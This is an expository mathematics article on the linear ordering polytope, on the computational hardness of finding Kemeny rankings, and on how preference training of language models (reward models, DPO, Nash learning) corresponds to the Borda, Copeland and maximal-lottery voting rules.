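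Grötschel, Jünger and Reinelt studied the polytope in operations research, where it helps in finding the ranking with the largest total weight in a weighted graph. Doignon and colleagues note that people took some time to realise that psychologists were studying the same polytope, and cite a 1992 paper by Reinhard Suck as one that makes the connection.

Doignon and Rexhep collected the facet counts from computer calculations by Thomas Christof, Reinelt and Rafael Martí. In the table, two facets are the same type if renaming the responses turns one into the other.

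| Responses | Rankings | Dimension | Facets | Types of facet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 20 | 2 |
| 5 | 120 | 10 | 40 | 2 |
| 6 | 720 | 15 | 910 | 5 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 21 | 87,472 | 27 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 28 | at least 488,602,996 | at least 12,231 |

The first four counts are easy to check by hand. There are m(m−1) conditions p(a,b) ≥ 0 and m(m−1)(m−2)/3 triangle inequalities, which makes 20 + 20 = 40 facets for five responses. For six responses, these formulas give only 70 of the 910 facets. Another 120 are fence inequalities, since there are 20 ways to choose which three responses are the a's and six ways to pair them with the b's. The remaining 720 belong to two other types. For seven responses, only 112 of the 87,472 facets are triangle inequalities or conditions p(a,b) ≥ 0.

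For eight responses, the facet count is a lower bound, and *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* reports no complete description for more than seven. A tournament on eight responses is still easy to test by brute force, because there are 40,320 rankings, about 1/12,000 of the number of known facets.

### More families, but no full list

After the fence inequalities, researchers looked for broader families of conditions. Gilboa (1990), in *A necessary but insufficient condition for the stochastic binary choice problem*, introduced the diagonal inequalities, which include Cohen and Falmagne's conditions as special cases. He also gave a tournament that satisfies both the diagonal inequalities and a set of conditions proposed by Peter Fishburn but is not realizable, so neither set is sufficient.

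One group of diagonal inequalities is easy to derive from the fences. If we multiply the first sum in a fence inequality by a whole number t, the left side for a single ranking is at most

t·r − r(r−1)/2,

whose largest value is t(t+1)/2. This gives a new inequality with t(t+1)/2 on the right side. Suck and, independently, Janny Leung and Jon Lee showed that it defines a facet when there are at least three pairs and t is between 1 and k − 2. Leung and Lee called it a reinforced fence inequality. Their paper, *More facets from fences for linear ordering and acyclic subgraph polytopes* (1994), also contains the smallest facet known at the time that cannot be written as a limit on how many preferences from some list a ranking can satisfy.

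The larger coefficient can rule out tournaments that satisfy the ordinary fence inequalities on the same pairs. One example has four pairs, with p(aᵢ,bᵢ) = 0.53 for each pair, p(aᵢ,bⱼ) = 0.1 whenever i and j differ, and even splits elsewhere. All triangle inequalities hold. The left side of the ordinary fence inequality is 2.12 − 1.2 = 0.92 for the four pairs and 1.59 − 0.6 = 0.99 for any three of them, both within the limit of 1. With t = 2, however, the left side is 4.24 − 1.2 = 3.04, above the limit of 3, so the tournament is not realizable.

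Fishburn (1992), *Induced binary probabilities and the linear ordering polytope*, is subtitled a status report. By then, the problem had been completely solved for five responses, and a growing number of necessary conditions were known for more than five. Gilboa and Monderer (1992), in *A game theoretic approach to the binary stochastic choice problem*, gave a condition equivalent to being realizable. They describe it as an implicit characterisation, which helps in deriving explicit conditions but does not list them all. They used it to derive a family of conditions that covers both Cohen and Falmagne's and Fishburn's.

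Mathieu Koppen found a different generalisation in 1995, based on graphs. Each pair (aᵢ,bᵢ) is a dot, and lines connect some of the dots. The new inequality subtracts p(aᵢ,bⱼ) and p(aⱼ,bᵢ) only if a line connects i and j. Its right side is the graph's stability number, which is the size of the largest set of dots with no two connected. If every dot is connected to every other, this number is 1 and the result is an ordinary fence inequality.

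For example, suppose five pairs of responses (aᵢ, bᵢ) are arranged in a pentagon, and everyone prefers each b to the a's of the two neighbouring pairs. Annotators split evenly on every other comparison, including aᵢ against bᵢ. No ranking can put a above b in two neighbouring pairs, because that would create a cycle, so each annotator can prefer aᵢ to bᵢ in at most two of the five pairs. But the shares of annotators who prefer aᵢ to bᵢ sum to 5/2. No mixture of rankings can therefore produce this tournament, although it satisfies every triangle inequality and the ordinary fence inequality for all five pairs.

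Koppen proved that, apart from the trivial case of a single dot, these inequalities define facets exactly when the graph has at least three dots, is connected, and has a stability number that increases when any line is removed. Doignon and colleagues combined his construction with the reinforced fences by giving each dot its own weight. In *Weighted graphs defining facets*, Doignon, Fiorini and Joret (2008) sorted the graphs in this combined family by the total weight of the dots minus twice the right side of the inequality. For each value of this difference, a finite number of basic graphs generate all the others by replacing lines with paths made of an odd number of lines. For example, the difference is 1 for both a triangle and a pentagon, and replacing one side of the triangle with a path of three lines gives the pentagon.

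Even this combined family includes only some of the polytope's facets. Doignon and Rexhep list several other families, one of which includes a facet for 14 or more responses that involves 21 preferences, of which a ranking can satisfy at most 17. They had set out to classify, for several similar polytopes, the facets whose inequalities use only the numbers −1, 0 and 1. They did not attempt this for linear orders because there were too many facets of too many kinds.

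In 2005, Doignon and colleagues saw "little hope" that anyone would ever complete the list. One obstacle is its length. For 20 responses, it includes 20!/10!, or about 670 billion, fence inequalities with ten pairs alone. A long list can still be useful, because for some problems a computer can find a violated inequality without checking every one. Doignon and Rexhep therefore leave open the possibility of a very long description with a nice mathematical structure. But the membership problem is NP-hard, so no such structure could lead to a fast test for every tournament unless P = NP.

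A violated triangle or fence inequality is a short proof that a tournament is not realizable, because anyone can check that the inequality is valid and that the shares violate it. Every unrealizable tournament violates at least one facet inequality. Complexity theorists expect that some unrealizable tournaments have no short proof that they are unrealizable. If so, some facet inequalities have no short proof that they are valid.

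## 1972 to 2026: finding the single best ranking is NP-hard

A mixture of rankings reproduces how people divide on every pair, but social choice theorists have more often looked for a single ranking that fits the whole population as well as possible. In 1959, the mathematician John Kemeny proposed choosing the ranking that agrees with the largest number of individual comparisons. Finding this ranking is NP-hard, even with only three voters.

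### Kemeny's ranking

The score of a proposed ranking σ is

K(σ) = the sum of p(a,b) over all pairs in which σ places a above b.

This score is the number of pairs on which an annotator agrees with σ, averaged over all annotators. A Kemeny ranking is one with the highest score. The formula depends only on the shares, so it applies to any weighted tournament, realizable or not.

Suppose p(A,B) = 0.6, p(B,C) = 0.6 and p(C,A) = 0.55, so the majorities form a cycle. The ranking ABC scores 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.65. BCA and CAB score 1.55, ACB and BAC score 1.45, and CBA scores 1.35. The Kemeny ranking is therefore ABC, which agrees with the two stronger majorities and contradicts the weakest, C over A.

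The score is a linear function on the linear ordering polytope. Let x(a,b) be 1 if the ranking places a above b and 0 otherwise. Changing x(a,b) from 0 to 1 raises the score by p(a,b) − p(b,a) = 2p(a,b) − 1, so the score is a constant plus the sum of (2p(a,b) − 1) · x(a,b), with one term per pair. The Kemeny ranking is the corner of the polytope farthest in the direction given by these coefficients. The 2025 hardness proof uses this link to turn a membership test into a method for finding the best ranking.

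Operations researchers call the same task the linear ordering problem, in which each direction of each pair can have any weight. Only the difference between a pair's two weights affects which ranking is best. If the weights are whole numbers, then by Debord's theorem there is a group of voters, each with a consistent ranking, whose margins are twice these differences. Every such problem is therefore also a Kemeny problem.

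A statistical argument also supports Kemeny's choice. Phung and Hamel (2026), in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, note that it is the maximum likelihood estimate in the Mallows model, which treats each person's ranking as a noisy copy of one central ranking.

### Which arrows to reverse

On each pair, any ranking disagrees with a share of annotators at least as large as the minority. Reversing the majority's arrow increases that share by the gap between majority and minority, here called the arrow's lead. In the example, the minorities sum to 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.45 = 1.25, so every ranking has at least 1.25 disagreements per annotator. ABC adds 0.1 by reversing the arrow from C to A, and BCA adds 0.2 by reversing the arrow from A to B.

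A Kemeny ranking therefore minimizes the total lead of the arrows it reverses. Finding one is a weighted form of the feedback arc set problem, which is to order a directed graph's nodes so that as few arrows as possible point backwards. This is equivalent to removing as few arrows as possible so that no loops remain. Removing the backward arrows of any order eliminates all loops, and the nodes of any graph without loops can be ordered so that every arrow points forwards.

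Reversing the weakest arrow of the cycle gives the best ranking of three responses, but this rule can fail with four. The earlier tournament has a loop from A to B to C to D and back to A, plus arrows from A to C and from B to D. Suppose the arrow from D to A has a share of 0.65 and the others have 0.6. All triangle inequalities hold, so these shares can come from people with consistent rankings. The tournament has three loops, and all of them contain the arrow from D to A. The ranking ABCD reverses only this arrow, which has a margin of 0.3 (0.65 minus 0.35). Any ranking that keeps it must reverse an arrow on the path from A through B to D and another on the path from A through C to D. These paths share no arrow, so the reversed margins add up to at least 0.4. The Kemeny ranking is therefore ABCD, even though it reverses the strongest arrow in the tournament.

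Loops can also prove that a ranking is the best one. In this example, we can give the loops ABD and ACD a weight of 0.15 each. For any arrow, the weights of the loops that pass through it sum to no more than its lead. Every ranking must reverse at least one arrow in each loop, so it must reverse a total lead of at least 0.3. ABCD reverses exactly 0.3, so no ranking can do better.

Some tournaments always allow a proof of this kind, whatever whole-number weights their arrows have. *Tournament Ranking* (Song, Yang and Zang, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds the best ranking for these tournaments in a number of steps that grows at most like m⁹. The class includes all tournaments with up to five responses. Five is also the largest number for which the triangle inequalities completely describe the linear ordering polytope. With six or more responses, the best collection of loops sometimes falls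 short of the cost of the best ranking.

### From general graphs to four voters

Karp's 1972 list of 21 NP-complete problems includes the feedback arc set problem for general directed graphs. A short reduction from vertex cover, another problem on the list, shows why it is hard. The vertex cover problem is to choose the fewest nodes of an undirected graph such that every edge has at least one chosen endpoint.

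The reduction replaces each node v with an arrow from v-in to v-out, and each edge between u and v with two arrows, one from u-out to v-in and one from v-out to u-in. Each edge then creates a loop through the node arrows of both its endpoints. Removing the node arrows of a vertex cover breaks all loops. Removing an edge arrow is never better than removing the node arrow it leads into, because every loop through the edge arrow also passes through that node arrow. The smallest feedback arc set is therefore the same size as the smallest vertex cover.

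McGarvey's construction carries this over to elections. It adds two voters for each arrow of the graph and leaves all other pairs tied. The Kemeny ranking is then the order with the fewest backward arrows, because a tied pair adds the same number of disagreements in either order. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, as Zwicker (2018) recalls in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*.

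In this argument, the number of voters grows with the graph, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard with few voters and many candidates, as in combining the results of a handful of search engines. In 2001, Cynthia Dwork and her co-authors proved that the problem is NP-hard with only four voters.

Four voters are enough if we put a new candidate e in the middle of each arrow, so that an arrow from u to v becomes an arrow from u to e and another from e to v. The smallest feedback arc set keeps its size, because any loop through one half of an arrow also passes through the other half. The halves that leave original candidates form separate stars, each with an original candidate at its centre. Two voters can produce all these stars if both rank each centre directly above its own new candidates, but order the stars, and the new candidates within each star, in opposite ways. Two more voters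 produce the halves that lead into original candidates in the same way, except that they rank each centre directly below its new candidates. Each pair of voters is tied on every comparison except the arrows in its own stars, so the four together produce exactly the required arrows.

Adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings changes no margin, so the problem is also hard for every even number of voters from six up.

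### Tournaments without ties

The construction with four voters relies on ties, but an odd number of voters cannot tie. Every pair then has a majority and gets an arrow, which makes the graph a tournament. A hardness proof for an odd number of voters therefore requires the feedback arc set problem to be hard on tournaments. Song and colleagues credit the proof of this to Noga Alon (2006) and to Pierre Charbit, Stéphan Thomassé and Anders Yeo (2007).

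Filling in the missing arrows of a general graph creates new loops. One way round this obstacle is to replace each node by k copies, so that each original arrow becomes k² arrows, and to set all the other arrows by coin toss. Every ranking then reverses about half of the random arrows, by the same argument with Hoeffding's inequality that explained the narrow majorities. For a fixed graph, the differences between rankings in the number of random arrows reversed grow roughly like k^1.5, more slowly than k². With enough copies (polynomially many suffice), reversing one more original arrow therefore adds more reversals than any ranking could avoid among the random arrows. The best ranking of the tournament then gives the size of the smallest feedback arc set of the original graph. To avoid relying on chance, one can replace the coin tosses with explicit tournaments that behave similarly, such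 as the Paley tournaments.

All arrows in such a tournament have the same weight, so reducing annotators' votes to majority labels doesn't make the best ranking easy to find.

The tournaments must also come from a small number of voters. Bachmeier and colleagues checked the tournaments constructed in existing hardness proofs and found that seven voters could produce the one for Kemeny's rule. This showed that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard for every odd number of voters from seven up, but left the cases of three and five open.

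### Three voters

The problem is easy with two voters, since any ranking that respects every preference they share is a Kemeny ranking. Dwork and her co-authors asked about three voters in 2001, and in a 2009 paper Therese Biedl and colleagues still called that case "wide open".

Two independent proofs that finding the best ranking is NP-hard for three voters appeared in July 2026. Peters reports that OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the reduction in his proof and that he simplified it, partly with help from another model, Claude Fable 5. The other proof is in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026). Hardness for five voters follows by adding two opposite rankings.

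Both proofs start from maximum cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing the nodes of an undirected graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Peters represents each node by six blocks of candidates, A to F, which the three voters rank as follows:

- AEFBCD
- BDFACE
- CDEABF

Every majority is 2 to 1. The arrows include the loops ABD, BCE and CDF, no two of which share an arrow, so any order of the blocks reverses at least three arrows. Only two orders, ABCDEF and DAEBFC, reverse exactly three. They represent the two groups the node can belong to.

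Each edge of the graph adds two more candidates, ℓ and r. Among the blocks of one endpoint, ℓ loses to A and beats B, C, D, E and F. If the order of the blocks is ABCDEF, ℓ fits directly after A without reversing any arrow. If the order is DAEBFC, ℓ cannot come after A without also coming after D, so every position reverses at least one arrow. The arrows at the other endpoint differ but lead to the same numbers of reversals, and the best place for ℓ is at the endpoint where it reverses fewer arrows. The candidate r has different arrows, and it reverses fewer of them when the order is DAEBFC. The table counts the arrows that each candidate reverses in its best position, leaving out reversals that are the same in all three cases.

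| Orders at the edge's two endpoints | Reversed by ℓ | Reversed by r | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both ABCDEF | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Both DAEBFC | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each edge between the two groups therefore saves one reversal, so the best ranking corresponds to the largest cut. Each block contains many candidates, so ordering the blocks any other way loses more than it could gain from placing ℓ and r. Peters then writes out the complete rankings of three voters that together produce all the required arrows.

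Both papers are preprints, so they appeared without prior peer review. Having two separate proofs makes an error in the result less likely, and *Recognizing k-inducible Digraphs is NP-complete* (Brandt and Frank, 2026) cites both papers as having shown it.

In both proofs, every pair splits 2 to 1, and Madarasi showed that the problem becomes hard exactly at this two-thirds majority. If every majority is larger than two-thirds, the triangle inequality rules out cycles, so the majorities form a ranking, which is the unique Kemeny ranking. For any fixed number of voters that is at least three, the problem is NP-complete if majorities of two-thirds or less are allowed. With four voters, for example, it is easy if every pair splits at least 3 to 1 and hard if some pairs can be tied.

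Brandt and Frank prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether three voters could have produced a given tournament. They note that this is possible exactly when the tournament has three feedback arc sets, no two of which share an arrow. Each voter's disagreements with the majority form one of these sets, since all other arrows agree with that voter's ranking, and the sets don't overlap because at most one of the three voters can disagree with any given arrow. Brandt and Frank extend the result to graphs produced by any fixed number of voters above two, which Bachmeier and colleagues had left open. The membership problem is different because it prescribes the exact shares and allows any number of voters.

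### Recognising the best ranking

Checking whether a proposed Kemeny ranking is optimal is also hard. A higher-scoring ranking proves that it isn't, but there may be no short proof that it is. *Nearly Group-Separable Elections* (2026) credits Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2021) with proving that this check is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in which each "no" answer has a short proof. Madarasi proved the same for three voters. So unless NP equals coNP, the collections of loops used above to prove ABCD optimal cannot give a short proof of optimality for every tournament.

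Some pairs are nevertheless easy to order. Phung and Hamel use a family of tests, one of which compares a's lead over b with the total lead over a of all other responses that beat it. If a's lead over b is larger, every Kemeny ranking places a above b. Otherwise, moving a to just above b would gain a's lead over b and lose at most the total lead of the responses that beat a, so the score would rise. A response that beats every other therefore always comes first.

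The mirror image of this test compares a's lead over b with b's total lead over the other responses. In the three-response example, A leads B by 0.2 and only C beats A, by 0.1, so A must come above B. B also leads C by 0.2, and C beats only A, by 0.1, so B must come above C. The two tests determine the whole ranking. In larger tournaments, many pairs may pass none of the tests, but each pair that passes one reduces the remaining search.

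### Good rankings in polynomial time

An approximation algorithm guarantees a ranking whose total disagreement is at most some factor times the smallest possible. If individual rankings are available, choosing one annotator's ranking at random achieves a factor of 2 on average. This follows because the number of disagreements between two annotators is at most the sum of their disagreements with the Kemeny ranking, and averaging this bound over the choice of both annotators gives twice the optimum.

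If only the shares are available, one can add up each response's shares against all the others and rank the responses by total. In the three-response example, the totals are 1.05 for A, 1.00 for B and 0.95 for C, which gives the correct ranking, ABC.

Zwicker explains when this is exact. Any list of leads splits into a part that comes from differences between the responses' scores and a purely circular part. In the example, A leads B by 0.2, B leads C by 0.2 and C leads A by 0.1. The circular part is the average of these leads, 1/6. Subtracting it leaves A ahead of B by 1/30, B ahead of C by 1/30 and A ahead of C by 1/15, which is consistent with a single scale. When the circular part is zero, ranking by totals always gives a Kemeny ranking. Zwicker identifies the circular part as the source of the computational difficulty.

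When there is a circular part, ranking by the totals can produce more disagreements than the minimum. In the four-response example, the totals are 1.55 for A, 1.60 for B, 1.40 for C and 1.45 for D. The resulting ranking, BADC, has 3.05 disagreements per annotator, about 15% more than the Kemeny ranking's 2.65. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra proved that the method never produces more than five times the minimum number of disagreements when each pair's shares sum to 1, and that no smaller factor holds for all tournaments.

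Arthur Copeland's method, also simple, ranks responses by how many others they beat. According to Phung and Hamel, it stays within a factor of 4 of the optimum if the shares come from actual rankings, and within a factor of 9 for weighted tournaments in general. Knowing that a tournament is realizable therefore improves the guarantee without changing the algorithm.

These factors can be improved almost to 1. *How to Rank with Few Errors* (Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy, 2007) gives a polynomial-time approximation scheme for tournaments and for Kemeny's rule. For any fixed ε > 0, such a scheme achieves a factor of at most 1 + ε in polynomial time, though the running time may grow very quickly as ε shrinks. For feedback arc sets in general graphs, the best known factor grows with the number of nodes. Song and colleagues give it as a constant times log m · log log m.

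A near-best ranking is easier to find when comparisons are dense. Algorithms from the 1990s, including one by Sanjeev Arora, Alan Frieze and Haim Kaplan, find a ranking whose score is within εm² of the best. In a tournament, the scores of a ranking and its reverse sum to the number of pairs, m(m−1)/2, so the best score is at least half of that. When ε is small, an error of εm² is therefore a small fraction of the best score. But in a graph with 1,000 nodes and 3,000 arrows, an error of even 1% of m² is 10,000, which is more than the number of arrows.

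Density also helps in finding such a ranking. Suppose we divide the positions into ten equal groups and decide only which group each response belongs to. About a tenth of all pairs fall within the same group, so ignoring their order loses little, and using more groups loses even less. To choose the groups, we can take a small random sample of responses, try every way of assigning the sample to groups, and use each assignment to estimate where the other responses fit best. This works because every response has a share against every response in the sample. In a sparse graph, a small sample would usually miss most nodes' few neighbours. The number of assignments doesn't depend on m, but it can be enormous. A sample of 20 has 10²⁰ assignments to ten groups.

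Giving every missing pair a share of 1/2 would also turn a sparse graph into a weighted tournament. The approximation scheme would then apply, but it would not find a small feedback arc set. Each tied pair adds half a disagreement whatever the ranking, so the total is around m²/4, and an error of even a small percentage of that can exceed the number of arrows in the graph.

Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy's 2007 scheme improves on the older algorithms when people nearly agree. With m = 100 responses and ε = 0.01, an error of εm² is 100. If a minority of at least 10% opposes the majority on every pair, the total disagreement is at least 495, and the older algorithms exceed the minimum by at most about a fifth. If annotators are unanimous on every pair and some ranking reverses only ten arrows, the minimum is at most 10, so an error of 100 is too large to be useful. The 2007 scheme bounds the error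 relative to the minimum in both cases. Methods that compute approximate mixtures also build on single-ranking algorithms of this kind.

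## 2023 to 2026: preference training of language models read as voting

Training a language model on human comparisons requires settling disagreements between annotators, and the main methods match known voting rules. Standard reward training ranks responses by the totals of their preference shares. If developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a majority label, they get Copeland's rule. A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, targets a voting rule that can choose between responses at random.

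These rules can give different results even with only two kinds of annotator. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the responses ABC and 40% rank them BCA. Then p(A,B) = 0.6, p(A,C) = 0.6 and p(B,C) = 1. Response A is the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the others, but standard reward training gives B the highest reward.

### The Bradley–Terry loss and Borda's rule

Reward training usually relies on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response a has a reward r(a), and the probability that an annotator prefers a to b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where

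σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

This function rises from 0 to 1 as t increases. When two responses have equal rewards, the model predicts an even split. It predicts that 73% of annotators prefer the higher-reward response when the gap is 1, and 95% when the gap is 3. Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' labels as probable as possible. Each label "a over b" adds log(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))) to the loss, which is small when a's reward is far above b's.

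In practice, a neural network computes the rewards from the text of the responses. To isolate the voting rule, suppose that the shares are known exactly, that all pairs appear equally often, and that each response can have any reward. Training then minimises

L(r) = − the sum of p(a,b) · log σ(r(a) − r(b)) over all ordered pairs of different responses.

The Borda score of a response is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the rewards with the lowest loss rank the responses by their Borda scores.

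The first step is to differentiate the loss with respect to one reward. The derivative with respect to r(a) is the sum over all other responses b of

σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a,b).

At the minimum this sum is zero, so the shares that the model predicts for a have the same total as a's true shares.

For the second step, let F(t) be the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over all responses c. When t = r(a), the term for a is σ(0) = 1/2 and the other terms add up to a's total share, so F(r(a)) is a's total share plus 1/2. F is strictly increasing because σ is, so one response has a higher total share than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

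Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the first step to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Anand Siththaranjan and co-authors restated the theorem for language model training in 2023. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that even developers who want to stay neutral about how to combine preferences therefore end up with Borda's rule.

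The proof requires the loss to have a minimum at finite rewards. If everyone prefers one group of responses to all the rest, the loss keeps falling as the gap in reward between the groups grows. A small penalty of (λ/2)·r(a)² for each response prevents this. The penalty adds λt to F, which remains increasing, so the rewards still follow the order of the Borda scores.

In the 60/40 population, the Borda scores are 0.7 for B, 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C. If A's reward is set to 0, the loss is lowest when B's reward is about 0.31 and C's is about −1.24. The table compares the true shares with the shares these rewards predict.

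| Preference | True share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The totals agree, as the proof requires, but the individual shares do not. The reward model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, but 60% prefer A to B. More data would not correct this, because the calculation already uses the exact shares. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the same proportions, two annotators against three, in which reward training misses the Condorcet winner.

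The result also depends on which pairs developers choose to compare. If some pairs are more common in the data, the Borda score becomes a weighted average. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate this with a Condorcet cycle. Suppose 2/3 of annotators prefer A to B, 2/3 prefer B to C, and 2/3 prefer C to A. If all pairs appear equally often, the three rewards are equal. If the data contain only the pairs A–B and B–C, the best fit has a reward gap of log 2 for each pair. This puts A first and predicts that 80% of annotators prefer A to C, when only 33% do. Leaving out a different pair would put B or C first.

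### From rewards to a policy

The language model's policy is the probability that it gives to each response. Further training raises the average reward but penalises distance from the original model. The usual objective is

the average reward − (1/β) · KL,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. If the model can choose any probabilities, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr(a)) and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

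The constant β determines how much a small difference in reward affects the new model's output. Suppose the original model was equally likely to give A, B or C in the 60/40 example. With β = 1, the new model gives B about 1.36 times as often as A. With β = 10, it gives B about 21 times as often, so the 60% of annotators who prefer A rarely see A.

Direct preference optimization, another widely used method, uses no separate reward model. It fits the policy directly to the comparisons, using the same loss but replacing the reward with (1/β) · log(new probability/old probability). Under the same ideal conditions, it therefore reaches the same policy.

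### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

If developers reduce the votes to exact majority labels before training the reward model, every share becomes 1 or 0. A response's total is then its number of wins, so, by the same proof, training ranks responses by wins, as Copeland's rule does. In the 60/40 population, A has two wins, B one and C none, so A now comes first. The labels contain no cycle, so without a penalty the reward gaps grow without limit, but the order stays ABC.

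This requires panels large enough to identify the population's majority. Suppose many panels of three annotators judge each pair, and each panel contributes its majority label. A panel prefers A to B with probability 0.648, so the labels give A a Borda score of 0.648 and B a score of (0.352 + 1)/2 = 0.676. B still comes first. With panels of five, the scores are about 0.683 for A and 0.659 for B, and A wins. Public preference datasets have panels of about this size, so their labels can produce results between those of Borda's rule and Copeland's.

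### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Borda's and Copeland's rules rank the responses, so they have to break any cycle. A maximal lottery avoids this by giving each response a probability. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn later developed it.

The definition uses a game between two players. Each player chooses a response, a for the first and b for the second, and the second pays the first the margin

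M(a,b) = p(a,b) − p(b,a).

If the margin is negative, the first player pays. A maximal lottery is a random choice of response that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent plays. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that at least one exists. If both players use a maximal lottery, neither can gain by changing, so the game is in equilibrium.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery chooses it. In the 60/40 population, A has a margin of 0.2 over each of the others, so it gets probability 1. With a cycle of three responses, each one gets a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. For the shares p(A,B) = 0.6, p(B,C) = 0.6 and p(C,A) = 0.55, A gets 40%, B 20% and C 40%. Borda's and Kemeny's rules both put C last here, but the lottery must include C because it is the only response that beats A.

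The four-response tournament in the previous section shows how far the rules can diverge. A beats B and C, B beats C and D, and C beats D, each with a share of 0.6, while D beats A with a share of 0.65.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Kemeny | A, B, C, D |
| Borda | B, A, D, C |
| Copeland | A and B tied, then C and D tied |
| Maximal lottery | B 3/7, A 2/7, D 2/7, C 0 |

Response C gets no probability even though it belongs to a cycle that contains all four responses. Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, a maximal lottery gives probability only to responses in the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. Some members of that group can still get no probability, as in their example and this one.

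For a short list of responses, a linear program finds a maximal lottery in polynomial time. A language model has too many possible responses for this, so Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced, approximates the equilibrium through training. Developers train a preference model that takes two responses and estimates the share of people who prefer the first. They then train the language model to win as many of these comparisons as possible against an opponent, often made from its own earlier versions. With a fixed prompt, a finite list of responses and no penalty for moving away from the original model, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery. In practice, such a penalty applies to both the model and its opponent, which also makes the equilibrium unique.

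### What the shares reveal about the 60/40 population

The shares in the example determine the whole population. Since p(B,C) = 1, every ranking with positive weight places B above C, which leaves only ABC, BAC and BCA. Of these, only ABC places A above B, so it has weight 0.6. Both ABC and BAC place A above C, and their weights also sum to 0.6, so BAC has weight 0. The remaining 0.4 belongs to BCA.

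A developer who knew the exact shares could therefore recover both groups and their sizes, but none of the three methods does this. Borda's rule puts B first, the larger group's second choice. Copeland's rule and the maximal lottery choose A, which the smaller group ranks last.

Random choice doesn't solve this problem either. Suppose 45% of annotators rank the responses ABC, 45% BCA and 10% CAB. The majorities form a cycle, and by the rule for three responses the maximal lottery gives 80% to A, 10% to B and 10% to C. Equally many annotators rank A and B first, but A is eight times as likely to appear, because a maximal lottery balances wins and losses between responses, not the sizes of groups of people.

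### How often do majorities form cycles?

If majorities form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, no single reward function can agree with all of them, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). When there are no ties, the converse also holds, because majorities without a cycle form a ranking, and any rewards that decrease down that ranking agree with every majority. Liu and colleagues state this as a theorem and then ask how likely a cycle is when k annotators each rank m responses.

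Their first result assumes that each annotator draws a ranking independently and that all m! rankings are equally likely. Social choice theorists call this assumption impartial culture. For any k and m of at least 3, the probability of a cycle is at least

1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂m),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on k or m.

A simple argument gives this kind of bound for three annotators. Their rankings of three given responses produce a cycle in 12 of 216 possible combinations, or 1 in 18. If we split the responses into separate groups of three, the groups are independent, so the probability that none contains a cycle is (17/18) raised to the number of groups. For 300 responses, this is about 0.3%. The true probability of having no cycle is lower, because cycles can also occur in triples outside these groups.

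The second result replaces equal probabilities with the Luce model. Each response a has a positive weight v(a). An annotator chooses the top response with probability proportional to its weight, chooses the second from the remaining responses in the same way, and continues until the ranking is complete. If all weights lie between two fixed positive bounds, the probability of a cycle still approaches 1 exponentially fast, but the constants depend on k and the bounds.

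Liu and colleagues also show that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely. For a fixed k of at least 3 and bounded weights, its probability shrinks like

m^(1 − k/⌈k/2⌉),

apart from logarithmic factors, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is m^(−1/2) for three annotators, m^(−2/3) for five and m^(−1) for any even number. Lisa Sauermann had proved the rate for odd numbers of annotators under impartial culture in 2022. It follows that the maximal lottery for these annotators is almost certain to mix several responses when m is large.

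A rough calculation explains the rate for three annotators under impartial culture. No other response can rank above the winner in two of the three rankings. If a response is about a fraction u of the way down every ranking, any two annotators will both place about u²m responses above it, so a winner's u can be at most about 1/√m. A given response ranks that high in all three rankings with probability about m^(−3/2), and any of the m responses could win, so the chance that a winner exists is about m^(−1/2).

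Liu and colleagues conclude that a single reward cannot fully capture human preferences and recommend more work on methods that don't use rewards. Their theorems support a narrower conclusion. In the Luce model, the share of the whole population that prefers a to b is v(a)/(v(a) + v(b)), which is exactly the Bradley–Terry model with rewards log v(a), so one reward function reproduces every share. If the weights all differ, the population's majorities contain no cycle and the response with the largest weight is a Condorcet winner. The cycles appear because a small, fixed panel judges a growing number of responses, many of which are almost equally popular, so the panel's majority often differs from the population's. Under impartial culture, every population share is 1/2 and the cycles are entirely due to sampling. Liu and colleagues do not settle what happens when the panel and the number of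 responses grow together, and they note that annotators usually rank only a few responses.

For whole populations and three responses, they simulated random mixtures of the six rankings, with every list of weights equally likely. About 6% of the mixtures gave a cycle. This figure also depends on the assumed distribution, and real populations are not random draws from it.

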